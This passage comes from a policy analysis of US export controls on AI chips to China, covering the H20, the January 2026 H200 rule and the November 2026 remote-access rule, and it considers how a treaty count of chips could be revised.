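
| Condition | H20 | Why it escapes |
|---|---|---|
| TPP of 4,800 or more | 2,368 | TPP is half the threshold |
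| TPP of 1,600 or more, density of 5.92 or more | 2,368 and 2.9 | Density is half the threshold |
| TPP from 2,400 to 4,800, density from 1.6 to 5.92 | 2,368 and 2.9 | TPP is 1.3% too low |
| TPP of 1,600 or more, density from 3.2 to 5.92 | 2,368 and 2.9 | Density is 9% too low |

A TPP just 32 points under a threshold is unlikely to be an accident. Nvidia did the same with a gaming graphics card. The RTX 4090 had a TPP of about 5,300, and by the end of 2023 Nvidia had released a version for China, the 4090 D, with a TPP of about 4,700.

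The 2023 rule did not limit memory bandwidth, so Nvidia could give the H20 faster memory than the H100 has and make the chip better at generating text. Nvidia had samples within weeks of the rule.

Officials did not act against the H20 until April 2025, a year and a half after the rule. They told Nvidia by letter, without publishing a new formula, that it needed a licence for the H20 and for any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth, its link speed or a combination of the two. They said they were concerned that Chinese buyers might use the chips in supercomputers. The H20's ratings stayed the same throughout this period, but in July the government said it would grant licences after all, and in August it agreed to do so in return for 15% of the revenue.

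Two other rules, both from January 2025, were meant to stop China from obtaining chips through other countries and through chip factories. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* explains that the AI Diffusion Rule would have allowed most countries about 50,000 H100-equivalents each. The paper warned that exporters would probably apply before they had firm orders, to reserve part of a country's quota, and that BIS would struggle to keep its records accurate. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, so the quota was never tested.

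### January 2026: a rule drawn around existing chips

In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China. Earlier rules had treated the chip as too capable for that market, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*. BIS issued the rule on 13 January 2026, five weeks after the announcement. This time Washington was not closing a gap but loosening a restriction. Officials would now consider each licence application on its merits, instead of presuming that they should refuse it, if a chip had:

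- a TPP below 21,000
- a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) names two chips that qualify, the H200 and AMD's MI325X. Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing Washington's new AI accelerator export rules* lists the H200 with a TPP of 15,832 and a bandwidth of 4,800. It lists the MI325X with a TPP of 20,800, 1% below the limit, and a bandwidth of 6,000. Officials seem to have chosen limits that fitted these chips, whereas Nvidia had designed the H20 to fit a rule.

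The rule also makes it difficult to design a new chip for the Chinese market. A company may ship China at most half as many units of a product as it has shipped to customers for use in the United States. A chip made only for China has no American sales, so its limit is zero. According to its summary, the rule covers only chips that were already on sale in the United States when BIS published it, but the regulatory text does not include this condition.

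Before export, an independent American laboratory must check four ratings: TPP, memory bandwidth, link speed and the capacity of the memory packaged with the chip. It can test a sample it chooses, and it confirms that the chips perform at or below the figures in the licence application. Link speed and memory capacity have no ceiling, so they can be as high as the exporter likes, provided it declares them correctly.

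BIS defined link speed as the total in both directions, which avoids the confusion between one-way and two-way figures that affects comparisons of Nvidia's and Huawei's chips. Manufacturers must count bandwidth to memory in either the memory figure or the link figure. But link speed has no ceiling, so a designer could in principle attach extra memory through the links and keep the memory figure below 6,500. Officials could notice this in the application and refuse the licence, whereas inspectors applying a fixed treaty formula would have to accept the chip at its formula score.

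### How many chips does 50% allow?

The volume limit depends on what the government counts. CNAS estimates that Nvidia had sold about two million H200s by the end of 2025, 85% of them to American customers:

- American H200s: 2,000,000 × 0.85 = 1,700,000
- limit for China: 1,700,000 × 0.5 = 850,000

Adding the MI325X brings the total to about 890,000 H200-equivalents. CNAS stops there because the government takes its share of sales through a 25% tariff that covers only those two chips. If officials licensed every chip eligible under the rule, including the H100 and other AMD products, the total would be 2.3 million. The two totals use the same technical limits and 50% rule, and differ only in which chips are approved.

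These totals measure computing speed, not memory bandwidth. Each H200 has 43% more memory bandwidth than an H100, so 850,000 H200s could generate up to as much text as 1.2 million H100s.

The limit can also rise, because it depends on all American sales since a chip's launch. In *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s* (2026), IAPS expects it to rise at first by about 150,000 chips a quarter, which would require American sales of about 300,000 a quarter. CNAS expects little growth, because American customers have moved to newer chips. CNAS's view looks more plausible, because IAPS based its figure on Nvidia's 2024 production, and CNAS reports that sales of that generation of chips fell sharply after 2024.

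The limit itself is also ambiguous. It is given in units of a product in the rule's introduction, but in total TPP in the certification that exporters must provide. The two measures give the same answer for a single model but may give different answers for several models together, for example if a company has sold a million H200s and a million A100s in the United States and wants to send China only H200s.

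| Reading of the 50% limit | H200s allowed |
|---|---|
| Each model separately | 500,000 |
| Both models together, by TPP | 658,000 |
| Both models together, by units | 1,000,000 |

The certification refers to American sales of "the same advanced computing commodities", which suggests a separate limit for each model. A treaty with a similar clause would need to state this outright, since the most generous reading allows twice as many chips as the strictest.

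Chips approved for export may still go unsold. CNAS reports that Chinese customs officials told agents that H200s could not enter the country, and that the government advised companies to buy them only when necessary.

### November 2026: rented computing

All of these rules applied to exporting chips, so a Chinese company could still rent the same chips in a data centre abroad. Data centres in Southeast Asia have increasingly offered this since 2022. Singh (2026), in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, cites an Institute for Progress estimate that rented capacity could make up a quarter of China's AI computing by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027.

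BIS addressed this on 16 November 2026. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) reports that exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if they know that it gives a Chinese-owned company access to a total of more than 12 million TPP, the combined rating of about 758 H100s. Data centres that share work count together, so an operator cannot avoid the licence requirement by dividing a customer's chips among several buildings. The control also covers chips that an operator already owns and later rents to such a customer. Data centres already providing this much computing have 90 days to obtain a licence.

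The rule also applies TPP to rented computing, although TPP understates how much text an H20 can generate. A limit of 12 million TPP would allow a Chinese customer to rent about 758 H100s or 5,070 H20s. The H20s could generate as much text as about 6,100 H100s, eight times what the 758 could. Finding a foreign operator with that many H20s might be hard because Nvidia made them for China, but a designer could build another chip with the same strengths.

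The same rule, which took effect on 19 November, formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), published on 1 December, describes the new rule as the current law. BIS may change the details, since it is accepting comments until 19 January 2027.

### Four years of delays

The next table compares how long companies could use each gap before Washington acted.

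| Gap | In use from | Washington acted | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slower links: A800 | November 2022 | October 2023 | 11 months |
| Slower links: H800 | March 2023 | October 2023 | nearly 7 months |
| Low TPP and fast memory: H20 | early 2024 | April 2025 | over a year |
| Computing rented abroad | October 2022 | November 2026 | about 4 years |

Technical difficulty explains only part of the delay. IFP says people in the industry could see the importance of chips like the H20 about a year before the government acted. Politics also mattered. In November 2026 the Treasury Secretary said the Commerce Department had been late to restrict Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting chips to China. ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026) reports that President Trump suggested the Commerce Secretary might have waited to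 avoid a "blow up" with Beijing.

Acting quickly has drawbacks too. Companies complained that the 2022 rule was too complex to follow and that they had too little time to prepare. BIS replied that six months' notice would have let Chinese buyers stockpile equipment and components. In 2024, plans to control high-bandwidth memory leaked almost six months before the rule, and IFP says Huawei used the time to buy a year's supply.

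### Where the comparison with a treaty fails

The export controls are the nearest thing to a real test of a chip count, but they differ from one in two ways.

Export controls use thresholds, whereas a treaty would add up chips' scores. Nvidia's H20 has a TPP of 2,368, and the 2023 rule would have restricted it at 2,400, so a reduction of 1.3% decided whether Nvidia could sell it freely. Under a treaty cap, the same reduction would only lower the chip's score by 1.3%. Designers would have no threshold to stay under, but they would still gain by putting as much performance as possible into whatever the score left out. The H20's fast memory, which TPP does not count, would be as useful under a TPP cap as it was under the 2023 rule.

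The other difference is that the US government can change its rules alone and at short notice, whereas in a treaty the government that benefits from an error would have to agree to correct it. In a notice published on 9 April 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) moved a deadline for chip designers under the chip-factory rules from 13 April to 31 December. CNAS points out that the administration could also change the H200 policy at any stage or approve exports above its limit.

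The earlier example of two national fleets shows how much that could ask of a government. Country B had 1.5 million H20s and 500,000 Huawei 910Cs, which counted as 605,000 H100-equivalents by TPP. If the parties raised the H20's score from 0.15 to 1.2 to reflect its text-writing speed, B's total would become:

1,500,000 × 1.2 + 500,000 × 0.76 = 2,180,000

B's count would more than triple even though it had bought no new chips. Under a cap of a million, B would go from well below the cap to more than double it. B would almost certainly refuse, or ask for a higher cap in exchange.

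### Ways to revise a treaty count

Negotiators could provide for revision in at least five ways.

| Method | Who could block it | Dispute it would reopen |
|---|---|---|
| Standing commission | Either party, by withholding consent | Who gains from each new score |
| Scheduled re-rating | Nobody on the day, though a party could refuse to comply | Whether the original forecast was right |
| Automatic adjustment | Nobody directly, but whoever supplies the data could distort it | Whether the data are honest and the formula is fair |
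| Expiry and renewal | Either party, by refusing to renew | Everything, including the cap |
| Direct measurement | The owner, by refusing access | Secrecy and the choice of test |

Arms treaties handled complaints and technical changes mainly through commissions. Lowenthal stresses that SALT's Standing Consultative Commission was not a court. Governments could raise complaints and negotiate there, but nobody ruled on them. New START's commission could change technical provisions without a new ratification only if the changes did not affect the parties' substantive rights or obligations. A new score for a common chip would hardly meet that test. A commission would therefore be most useful for chips that nobody owns yet, because neither side would have a large stock to defend.

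How a new chip is counted while the commission disagrees may matter more than the commission's powers. If the chip counted as zero until both sides approved a score, its owner would benefit from every month of delay. Negotiators could reverse this incentive by giving each new chip a high provisional score, such as the largest of its TPP, memory bandwidth and link speed relative to an H100. An H20 would then count as 1.19 and an H200 as 1.43. The Groq 3 LPU would count as about 45 because of its very fast memory, which is clearly too high for a chip that can store so little, but its owner would have both the motive and the data to prove that. START I had a milder version of this safeguard, a minimum warhead count for new missiles based on how much they could lift.

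With scheduled re-rating, the parties would agree in advance that scores or limits change on certain dates. The rule for chip factories already does this on a small scale. It presumes that a chip is an AI chip if its transistor count exceeds a threshold, which CSIS puts at about 30 to 40 billion, depending on the year of export and whether the chip includes high-bandwidth memory. Such a schedule allows for the gradual rise in ordinary chips' transistor counts without a new decision each time. A schedule for training efficiency would be harder to set, because estimates of the yearly gain vary so widely. Fixed dates would also let owners plan when to stockpile. The parties could reduce that problem by applying each new score to chips that owners already hold, but that would bring back country B's objection.

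The 50% limit on H200 exports adjusts automatically. For every two chips sold in the United States, the limit for China rises by one, without a vote. But the exporter supplies the sales figures and profits from high ones. The limit can also never fall, even if American owners scrap their chips, because it is based on total sales since launch. IAPS doubts that BIS could check some of the other statements BIS requires, such as whether exports delay American orders. In a treaty, each government would supply figures that affected its own allowance, so the parties would need a source of data that neither controlled.

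A TPP count can include new chips automatically, since anyone who knows a chip's ratings can calculate its score. But designers can exploit a fixed formula, as the H20 showed, and changing the formula would require the parties' consent.

An expiry date gives a party that dislikes the count a chance to reopen it without breaking the agreement. But the agreement may expire with nothing to replace it, as New START did in February 2026. The parties could limit the damage by letting only the table of scores expire. The cap would continue, and chips would return to their high provisional scores until the parties agreed on new ones. Owners of almost every type of chip would then want a new table quickly, though a party that lost less under the provisional scores could still use the deadline as leverage.

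Testing chips directly would remove the need to guess their scores from their ratings, just as New START removed the need to guess missile loads by having inspectors check them. Governments would have to accept much more intrusive inspection, probably under a new agreement that their legislatures would have to approve. The January 2026 rule requires a laboratory headquartered in the United States with no financial interest in the sale, an arrangement Beijing would not accept for its own chips. The two sides might begin with a trial in which each tests the same few chips, and switch to tested scores only after their results agree. A government that expected to lose from the switch could keep finding fault with the trial, so the treaty would need to define success in advance, for example as results within 10% of each other on three successive tests.
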